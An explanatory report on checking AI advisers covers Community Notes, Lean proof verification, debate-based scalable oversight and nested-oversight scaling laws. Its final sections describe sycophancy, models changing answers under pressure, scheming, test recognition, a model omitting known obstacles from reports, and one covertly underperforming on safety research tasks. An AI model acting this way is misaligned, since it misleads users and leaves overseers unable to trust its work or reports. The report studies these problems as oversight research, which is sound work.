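The rater term is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. A rater's viewpoint is a number that the algorithm infers from their past ratings. Raters don't declare a party, but in practice negative numbers correspond to left-leaning raters and positive numbers to right-leaning ones. A note's viewpoint measures which side likes it more. The note term is the approval left after the model accounts for everything else, and serves as the note's helpfulness score. X displays a note when its score passes a threshold, usually about 0.40.

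Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, the rater terms are all zero, and raters have viewpoints of either −1 or +1. Every right-leaning rater gives a certain note 1 and every left-leaning rater gives it 0. The model fits this pattern with a note term of 0.2 and a note viewpoint of 0.5:

0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × 0.5) = 1

0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0

The note's score of 0.2 is too low for X to show it. The score would still be 0.2 if 90 of the 100 raters leaned right, even though 90 per cent of all ratings would be "helpful". Another note, which averages 0.75 from each side, gets a note term of 0.45 and a viewpoint of zero, and X shows it.

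The real algorithm also pulls each note's score towards zero, and a note needs a good number of favourable ratings to overcome this. Most notes never do. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell (2026) studied seven months of notes for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that wants government to stay out of content moderation. He found that 79.5 per cent of the human notes and 71.5 per cent of the AI notes were still marked "needs more ratings". Some of these had many ratings, but a filter held them back because their early support came mostly from one political side.

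Contributors can also write notes saying that a post is accurate, but X's code never shows these under the post, however highly people rate them, so readers see only notes that find fault. Wack and Warren's final sample contained 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about, and only 3.3 per cent of them displayed a note. These notes typically appeared about seven hours after the first question to Grok.

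### Do AI-written notes do better?

X began letting developers enrol AI note writers in 2025. Human contributors rate the bots' notes under the same rules as everyone else's. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI note writer and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence about each post. Another filtered the posts, dropping 29 per cent because people were unlikely to find them misleading and about 7 per cent for lack of evidence, and wrote notes for those it kept. The bot published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes that humans had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

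Purnell used 423,915 notes, covering September 2025 to March 2026, and his comparison came out the other way.

| | Li and Bakker | Purnell |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes | 1,614, from one bot | 31,464, from 24 bots |
| Human notes | 1,332, on the same posts | 392,451, on any post |
| Share of AI notes that X showed | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Share of human notes that X showed | 18.0% | 8.9% |

The human success rate is twice as high in Li and Bakker's data as in Purnell's, and the most likely reason is the choice of posts. X offers its AI writers only posts that enough users have flagged as potentially misleading, so those posts already have potential raters. Human volunteers write about whatever they like, including obscure posts that few raters will see. Purnell therefore compares AI notes on flagged posts with human notes on all posts.

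His comparison is also unfair to humans in another way. About 17.6 per cent of the human notes in his data classified the post as not misleading, and X never displays those. AI writers cannot submit them at all. Without these notes, the human rate becomes

35,118 ÷ (0.824 × 392,451) ≈ 10.9%.

This narrows the gap but does not close it. Purnell prefers another measure, the share of notes rated helpful among those that reached a final verdict, which was 88.8 per cent for AI and 68.5 per cent for humans. But this measure has the same bias, because a human note calling a post accurate can get a "not helpful" verdict but never a "helpful" one.

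Li and Bakker's raw figures are biased against the AI. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came before the bot's, so the human notes usually had longer to collect ratings. They received a median of 51, against 22 for the bot's, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they analysed individual ratings. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about ten points higher out of 100 than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. Second, they recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a given post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, and the difference in how many passed X's threshold was small enough to be due to chance.

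When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were identical 71 per cent of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8 per cent of cases and the human note in 13.2 per cent. This is a real but slight advantage for a single bot, which its makers refined over a month. Purnell's two-to-one ratio is probably due in large part to which posts the bots get to see.

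### Why "helpful" does not mean true

Raters can give reasons for their ratings, and these suggest that they preferred the sources and tone of AI notes but did not find them more accurate than human ones. In Li and Bakker's trial, people who approved of a note praised its sources more often if the bot had written it (58.2 per cent against 51.2). Critics of the bot's notes were less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15.4 per cent against 22.3). But they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones, 24.0 per cent against 22.6, a difference that could easily be chance. Purnell's figures for the same complaint were 31.9 and 31.6 per cent.

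The raters could also be mistaken, since they don't have to check the sources. Bridging filters out notes that only one side likes, but a note that repeats a false belief can pass if both sides share that belief. A true note can also fail because one side dislikes it. For example, a note summarising the best research on the identification law might never appear if supporters of the law rated it unhelpful.

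A note can also be accurate but unhelpful. In Purnell's data, the most common complaint about AI notes was "not needed", which appeared in half of their unfavourable ratings. Some bots fact-checked jokes, and one corrected a post about a public figure by pointing out that he was at a security conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had discussed there.

Raters tend to avoid the claims that readers most need help with. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) took 2,250 posts about COVID-19 vaccines for which somebody had proposed a note, and asked 382 people how hard the claims would be to check. X displayed a note on 9.3 per cent of the posts judged easiest and 5.0 per cent of those judged hardest. Contributors wrote just as many notes on the hard ones, but the number of ratings fell by about six and a half for each step up a five-point scale of difficulty.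 Most of the missing ratings were favourable.

The people who judged how hard each post was to check often disagreed, so the estimates are rough, but random disagreement would tend to hide a pattern rather than create one. Wack and colleagues also considered whether raters were holding back because the harder claims were true. They had a GPT model fact-check all the posts, and it did not find the harder ones significantly more likely to be true. Hard claims were also more believable. Posts that were both hard to check and plausible got a displayed note 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent for easy ones. The claim that a law cut turnout by two points is both plausible and hard to check, so a bot's success on Community Notes may be weak evidence of how it would handle that claim.

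The results for "AI notes" also mostly reflect the work of a few bots. In Purnell's table of individual accounts, seven of the 24 bots wrote 74 per cent of the AI notes and 82 per cent of those that X displayed.

X has not published who runs these accounts or which models they use. The accounts' share of all new notes rose from 0.2 per cent in September 2025 to 12.7 per cent in March 2026, and according to a May headline in Indicator, cited by Li and Bakker, eight bots wrote half of all notes. A mistake built into one bot could recur under thousands of posts. Two of the smaller bots had success rates of only 31.6 and 46.2 per cent among notes that reached a final verdict, below the bot average and well below the human figure.

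### When the answer key is wrong

All these tests depend on human judgement, which limits what they can show about a very accurate adviser. Suppose the reference standard is wrong about 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims. A perfect adviser would score 95 per cent because it would disagree with the standard on those 50, while an adviser that reproduced every human mistake would score 100 per cent.

More generally, if an adviser is right with probability *a*, the standard is wrong with probability *e*, and their errors are independent, the adviser's expected score is

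*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If *e* is 5 per cent and errors are independent, an adviser that is right 95 per cent of the time scores 90.5 per cent. But AI systems learn from what people write, so their errors are often not independent of the standard's. Suppose an adviser is wrong about 30 of the 1,000 claims, and the standard is wrong about the same 30. The adviser disagrees with the standard only on the other 20 claims the standard gets wrong, so it scores 98 per cent. The perfect adviser scores 95 per cent, so anyone choosing between them by score would pick the worse one.

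The fact-checkers who rated posts from X agreed with each other far less than this, only 59.3 per cent of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that they had only two possible answers, were equally accurate and made independent errors. Two people who are each right with probability *q* agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², so 59.3 per cent agreement would mean that each fact-checker was right about 72 per cent of the time. A perfect adviser would then agree with a fact-checker only 72 per cent of the time. On the same assumptions, Grok's 57.9 per cent agreement would mean that it was right about 68 per cent of the time. The real ratings were more complicated, so these figures are not estimates of anyone's accuracy, but they show that an agreement score can be well below an adviser's true accuracy.

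Testers can recover some of the lost information by rechecking the disagreements. In the example with 1,000 claims, they would recheck the 50 disputed ones and might find that the perfect adviser was right each time. This works only if they can follow the evidence once someone points it out. It also misses every claim on which the adviser and the standard share an error, because there is no disagreement to prompt a second look. Agreement with humans therefore cannot by itself show superhuman accuracy, so testers need another source of answers.

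### Forecasts

Forecasts can be scored against what actually happens, so they can show an AI outperforming people, which a test of agreement with human judges cannot do. Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events, runs a cup each season, and in 2026 an AI system won one for the first time.

A common way to score a forecast is to take the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't, and square it. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If such events really do happen 70 per cent of the time, the average is

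0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. The score rewards calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. It also rewards forecasters who can justifiably give probabilities further from 50 per cent.

One season is a short record. Over 50 independent questions of this kind, a person who always says 50 per cent would still beat the better forecaster about one time in twenty. With many entrants, the winner of a tournament has probably been lucky as well as skilful, so several high finishes would be stronger evidence than one win. A machine can also revisit every question far more often than a person with a job can, and some of its lead may come from those extra revisions. That would not make its forecasts less useful to a parliamentary committee, but beating the people who entered a tournament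 is easier than beating the best expert on each question. Organisers also have to choose questions that a public record can settle by a fixed date, which rules out most claims about causes.

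## How can people test the answers of a system that knows more than they do?

People can check some answers without knowing as much as the system that produced them. For example, if a system gives 89 and 97 as factors of 8,633, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm it. Finding the factors takes longer than checking them, and the check works equally well no matter who or what found them.

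### Proofs that check themselves

A proof assistant such as Lean, which checkers used for the Riemann proof, does the same for theorems. The author writes definitions and a statement in Lean's language, then a proof in which every step applies a rule of logic or an earlier result. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author defines an even number as twice a whole number and writes the two numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is also twice a whole number. Lean's kernel checks that each equality follows from the rules. If the author had written 2(*m* − *n*) by mistake, the kernel would have rejected the proof, because it applies the same check no matter who the author is.

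Lean's website runs a leaderboard on this principle. Anyone can submit a solution to one of its hard problems, and a program called comparator verifies it automatically. People still review the problems, because a kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. If someone had defined an even number as four times a whole number, the kernel would still accept the proof above, but it would be a proof about multiples of four. Experts therefore have to check the statement and its definitions, as they did for the Riemann Hypothesis, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

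Authors can also leave gaps in a proof. The keyword "sorry" makes Lean temporarily accept a step without proof, so checkers look for it. When OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no "sorry". An author can also add an unproved assumption as an axiom, which checkers can find by having Lean list every axiom the proof depends on.

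A later OpenAI release shows what happens without such checks. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts, mostly produced by an unreleased model. They covered 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof.

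OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that the company revised 14 others. A complete Lean version of the argument could not contain such an error, because the kernel would reject the step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reported that he is worried about the results without Lean proofs.

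Somebody has to read the arguments for those results, and that can be hard even for specialists. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The same mathematician asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". This didn't help, because two AI systems now disagreed and ChatGPT's verdict was also unchecked.

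Putting every result into Lean would take a lot of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. Lean also checks only the formal proof, not the paper published with it. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, as both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the result is probably safe, but readers of the paper were wrong to think that Lean had verified the argument in it.

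Outsiders also need access to the proof. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in the sense mathematicians require. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so no one else could check it.

OpenAI accepted more responsibility for claims that had passed a check. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, it took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. It called the October manuscripts raw research data and warned that the unformalised results might contain faults.

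### Why nobody can prove the turnout claim in Lean

A mathematical proof starts from definitions and axioms, but the claim that the identification law cut turnout by two points starts from ballots, registers and an assumption about what would have happened without the law. Lean could verify that 61 − 63 = −2, and even that this difference is the effect of the law if turnout in the state would otherwise have risen as much as in the comparison states. But Lean cannot check that assumption, because it is a claim about the world. An adviser could add it as an axiom and get a valid proof that the law cut turnout, and a rival could choose other comparison states, add the corresponding axiom and get an equally valid proof that it did not.

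People can still check parts of the claim if the adviser sets them out separately. A citizen can compare the adviser's figures with the official turnout table. A parliamentary researcher can rerun the adviser's code on the same data to see whether it gives the same estimate. These checks catch invented sources and bad arithmetic, which are common enough to make checking worthwhile. A narrower question remains about which states make a fair comparison, and the citizen and the researcher may both know too little to answer it.

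In scalable oversight, judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Debate is the method researchers have tested most on questions like this.

### How debate works

In a debate, two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. Each makes an opening argument, reads the other's and replies, often for three rounds, and then the judge decides. Developers can also train a model through debate by rewarding whichever copy wins, so that the model learns to persuade the judge.

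When Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a method in 2018, they assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent only has to find one part that fails and the judge only has to check that part. If they were right, training a model to win debates should make it more truthful.

Suppose two debaters give different totals for the ballots cast at 1,024 polling stations, and the judge has no time to add up the returns. She asks each debater for two subtotals, one for the first 512 stations and one for the rest. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. She picks a half they disagree about and asks them to split it again. After ten splits they disagree about a single polling station, and she can look up its return and catch the error without adding up all 1,024.

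This works because the total breaks into parts and the debate ends at a record the judge can check. An argument about causes may never reach such a record. The debaters could end up disagreeing about whether two states are alike, and the judge may find that no easier to decide than the original question. A dishonest debater can also spread an error over so many steps that its opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't say where the argument fails. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and some have designed more complex forms of debate to deal with it.

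Debaters trained to win may learn to exploit a judge's prejudices. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem, known as judge hacking. If the debaters are two copies of one model, they also share its blind spots, so neither will bring up evidence that the model has missed. If the model has aims of its own, its copies might even cooperate against the judge. Sometimes both of the answers being debated are wrong.

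### How well people judge debates

The experiment most similar to an argument about a voting law was about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream scientific views about the disease and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges considered claims from a set of 121 that experts had already checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. Each judge gave an initial answer, then either watched two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debate the claim or questioned a single copy, a format called consultancy. The consultant argues for an answer that the experimenters assign, which in this study was correct half the time.

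Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher for those who saw debates than for those who saw a consultant. Among sceptics the difference was only 4.7 points, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five even if the methods were equally good. The 448 sessions of each kind came from only 68 people, so they are weaker evidence than sessions with 448 different people would be.

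The judges were also overconfident. Always answering 50 per cent gives a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. The judges did only slightly better than that after debates (0.231) and worse after consultancy (0.335).

Judges who started with the right answer still had it at the end in only 49 per cent of the 140 sessions in which the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched in 75 per cent of the 83 sessions in which the consultant argued for the right one. True arguments therefore succeeded more often than false ones, which gives some support to the assumption behind debate. But false arguments still succeeded about half the time, which suggests that relying on one persuasive adviser is risky.

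*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) objects, however, that beating consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Real advisers are not wrong that often. The judge's accuracy can also mislead, because a judge who believes everything a good model says will be very accurate without supervising it at all.

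They propose measuring how much better an AI does with the judge when it argues for the truth:

log(*p*ₜ) − log(*p*𝑓)

Here *p*ₜ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI argues for it, and *p*𝑓 is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the measure is about 0.29 (with natural logarithms). For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the measure is zero. In the paper's own trial, debate scored best, and consultancy scored worse than having the judge answer without help. But the trial used only 100 school mathematics questions and one small AI model as the judge.

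Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments in 2026, in which a total of 507 people each judged one question, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. They chose topics most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change.

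The percentages for debate are consistent with a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. With so few judges, the final percentage has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The judges almost certainly improved, but they may have ended up no better than chance. Other judges, who watched a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance either.

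Some other results could help a committee or a jury. After the debates, judges who were at least 85 per cent confident were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges, although only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident. Combining several people's separate votes, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing a debate after watching it did not improve groups' accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, so members would do well to write down their answers before anyone speaks.

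### When the judge is a weaker AI

People can't watch a debate about every verdict a popular system gives, so developers would like weaker AI systems to do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they tried this. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068), and from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent for Google's small Gemma-3-4B. Most of the other models that weren't given prior beliefs showed no significant change.

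Rahman and colleagues got better results with AI judges. Models given personas resembling the study's human judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time after debates, compared with 70.1 per cent for the people. The two studies used different claims and models, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. An agency that wanted to use an AI judge would have to test that model on the kind of claim it would decide.

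*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate helps some AI judges and not others. It studies debate as a source of feedback for training models. A judge labels a model's answers right or wrong, and the model learns to produce more of what the judge approves, so approving a wrong answer teaches it to reason badly. In the paper's version of debate, a strong model proposes an answer, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with known answers.

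The experiment covered five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In three, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. In one of these three, the judge could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself, against 62.5 per cent for the stronger model. The other two pairings showed no benefit, and in those the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less for themselves when they had a critic. One checked for itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one, and otherwise mostly summarised what it had been told.

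Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If that holds elsewhere, a newspaper could get most of the value of a debate by asking one independent system to criticise a verdict before an editor sees it. But five pairings is a small sample, and code and logic puzzles are much easier to check than political claims. Elasky and colleagues also measured only the quality of the labels and did not train a model on them. Carro and colleagues mention two other 2026 experiments that did train models through debate. In one, training made the model less likely to game its reward, but in the other the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

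### Judges who already trust the machine

In most debate experiments the judge doesn't know which answer the AI actually favours, but a citizen usually does because she has just read its verdict. She may also know that the system is generally right. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, can then weaken her scrutiny.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. Each person answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model was usually right but not always, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that it was right on exactly three of the four. People could question the model for as long as they liked, and their final answers were right 71 per cent of the time, compared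 with the 75 per cent they would have got by accepting all of its answers.

People ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer in the conversation, although it had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it beforehand. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer by asking in different ways. But people lost more by rejecting correct answers than they gained in these 72 cases.

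Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. This made them less inclined to follow the model, and they did better on the questions it got wrong. But the researchers had not originally planned that comparison, and the two-sided arguments did not significantly improve performance overall. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

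Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The combination probably did better partly because the people knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. If an adviser is right 99 per cent of the time, a judge who wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its correct answers loses almost five percentage points of accuracy, and can gain at most one point by catching every mistake. Any method for supervising a very accurate system therefore has to produce more accurate judgments than simply believing the system would, and few experiments make that comparison.

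### What happens as the gap widens

No experiment can yet use a superintelligent debater. Researchers can, however, vary the gap between present models and see how quickly oversight gets worse. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the expected chance that the stronger one wins is

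1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

For a gap of 400 points this is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91 per cent. The researchers rated general ability using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They had models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and an overseer tries to stop it. They also rated separately how well each model played each side of each game.

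They used these ratings to study nested oversight, in which a trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Suppose a game favours the overseer, who beats an equally capable opponent 91 per cent of the time. An opponent 400 points stronger cancels this advantage, so the overseer wins only half the time. With an intermediate system halfway between them, each checker faces an opponent 200 points stronger and wins 76 per cent of the time. Both checks have to succeed, so the overall chance of success is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58 per cent. With four steps of 100 points it drops to 52 per cent, because every extra step is another chance to fail.

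Engels and colleagues estimated the best achievable success rate in each game when the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater with the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a computer program | 10.0% |
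| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The 51.7 per cent estimate for debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50 per cent of the time. Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a player who acts at random almost never wins those. As the gap grows further, the estimate for debate settles at about 50 per cent, which would mean the judge learns nothing from the debate.

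The measurements behind the estimates are more encouraging. Greater capability made models better judges but not much better at winning debates, which suggests that institutions should use the strongest judge they have good reason to trust. Nobody ran the whole chain of checks, so the nested figures are extrapolated from those trends. The models also misbehaved only because the researchers told them to.

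Debate is the most relevant of the four games to public facts. The main version used questions about common misconceptions, and the judge had to decide which side was right. Backdoor Code is also somewhat relevant, because a turnout estimate may depend on thousands of lines of code that a committee's researcher would have to inspect. Mafia and Wargames test whether an overseer can catch or contain a hostile player, which is little evidence of whether a citizen can recognise a false claim. None of the games involves missing records or disputed definitions. They also require a winner, whereas a citizen who can't tell which side is right may leave the question undecided.

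### A debate about the turnout law

Suppose a parliamentary researcher wants to use debate to check the claim that the identification law cut turnout by two points. She would do better to ask whether the law cut turnout by at least one point, since the answer has to be yes or no. If she asks "two points or no effect?", the truth could be one point and both debaters would be wrong.

The debater arguing yes uses comparison states that show a two-point loss, and its opponent uses others that show no effect. In the second round, the opponent points out that two of the first debater's states had unusually close races for governor that year, which may have raised turnout. The first debater replies that its opponent's states had closed many polling stations, which may have lowered turnout. The researcher can check both facts in public records, but checking them won't show her how much either one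 affected turnout.

She then asks how closely each group of states had followed her own state's turnout in the four elections before the law. Suppose the first group stayed within half a point every time and the second was off by as much as three points. She can check these figures in a short table, and they give her a good reason to prefer the two-point estimate. They don't prove it right, because something else may have changed in the state in the same year as the law. Still, the debate has replaced a question she couldn't answer with several she can, and she can't expect more from it here.

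The experiments suggest some precautions. The researcher could start with a single independent critique and hold a full debate only if the critique raises a serious objection. The critic should be a different model from the one that gave the verdict, because two different models are less likely to miss the same evidence. If the committee's members judge the debate themselves, they should include both supporters and opponents of the law and vote separately before discussing the debate.

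None of this shows how often such debates lead to the right answer, because there is no answer key for the effect of a real law. Testers could create cases with known answers by taking turnout records from states that passed no such law, hiding the states' names, and subtracting two points from some of the records after a chosen year. Debaters would then argue about whether each state had lost turnout, and the testers would know which ones had. This would leave out some of the difficulties of a real case, such as other changes in the same year as the law. But if judges can't find a planted two-point effect, a committee shouldn't rely on them to find a real one.

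## Could the adviser mislead, for its own ends or for those who control it?

Planted turnout effects would show testers how often an adviser is wrong, but not why. A wrong verdict may be an honest mistake, or the adviser's training or instructions may have slanted it.

Two equally accurate advisers can do different kinds of harm. Suppose each judges 1,000 claims about election laws and gets 50 wrong, making both 95 per cent accurate. The first misinforms both sides about equally because 25 of its errors favour each party, while all 50 of the second's errors favour one party and push every reader the same way. A lopsided pattern is a reason to look for a cause, but it doesn't prove that anyone intended it, because the system may have learned from text in which one side's claims are more common.

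If an AI adviser misleads, the cause may be training that rewards answers people like, or aims its developer didn't intend it to have. An owner or a government may also have deliberately shaped its answers.

### Answers that please the user

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. A model trained this way can learn sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that human raters tended to prefer answers matching a user's stated views, and that five AI assistants gave different answers depending on what the user seemed to believe. When a user doubted an answer and asked whether the model was sure, one early model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

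Those models are now old, but the incentive remains. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this had weakened the signal limiting sycophancy.

A sycophantic adviser can mislead people in opposite directions on the same public question by agreeing with each of them. If a woman writes, "I read that the ID law cut turnout, is that right?" and her brother asks whether it's true that the law had no effect, the adviser says yes to both. Nobody ordered it to give either answer, but each sibling can now cite it against the other. The woman can protect herself a little by asking without giving her opinion, then asking again in a new conversation as if she believed the opposite. A change in the answer would show that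 the adviser is swayed by the opinion she states, and would give her no evidence about the law's effect.

### Testing honesty apart from knowledge

The same comparison, done systematically, can distinguish a model's honesty from its accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues first asked models factual questions in several neutral ways, to find the answer each model gave consistently. They then asked under pressure, for instance after telling the model to act as a press officer for a company with something to hide. They measured accuracy by comparing the neutral answers with the truth, and honesty by comparing the pressured answers with the neutral ones. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many contradicted their neutral answers under pressure.

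An example with invented numbers shows why both measures matter. Two advisers each judge 1,000 yes-or-no claims, first neutrally and then after a campaign has told them which answers it wants.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when asked neutrally | 950 | 850 |
| Right answers reversed under pressure | 190 | 9 |
| Wrong answers reversed under pressure | 10 | 1 |
| Right under pressure | 770 | 842 |

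A has more knowledge, but B is the better adviser for anyone who can't be sure who wrote the adviser's instructions. The ten cases in which pressure changed A's answer from wrong to right still count as dishonest, because A didn't give the answer it would have given without the pressure.

Pressure tests can exaggerate the problem, since a person who asks for a press release knows she is getting advocacy. They can also miss it, because they treat the model's neutral answer as its best analysis and so find only slant that changes with the situation. If a developer has trained a model to say that AI needs no regulation, the model will say so with or without pressure and appear perfectly honest. A model that can detect when it is being tested may also answer differently at other times.

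### Systems with aims of their own

If graders can't see whether a model did its work, training may teach it to report success either way. More speculatively, a model could acquire aims that extend beyond a single task and mislead people to protect those aims, which researchers call scheming.

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt to train scheming out of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers taught the models to consult written principles against deception and covert action before acting. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures persisted, and the researchers cautioned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests.

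Recognition can produce an impressive result by itself. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10 per cent of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, the testers will see covert action in only

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

of cases, while users still experience the full 10 per cent. For recognition alone to explain o3's improvement, the model would have had to go from recognising no tests to recognising about 97 per cent of them. That seems a lot for a 2025 model, so some of the improvement was probably real. The same argument would be less reassuring about a stronger system.

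Later models recognise tests more often. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which he already considered highly aware of them. OpenAI also found that the newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A fact-checker that did this might tell a committee that turnout fell by two points without mentioning that it had failed to open the returns from three counties. Even if the estimate were right, the committee would trust it more than it should.

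OpenAI researchers gave GPT-6 Astra matched programming tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the model met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and about 16 per cent on the others. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that this was strategic. He suggested that the model treats the safety tasks as dubious but avoids refusing them openly. Whether or not the model is acting strategically, the person who asked for the work gets a worse result without being warned.

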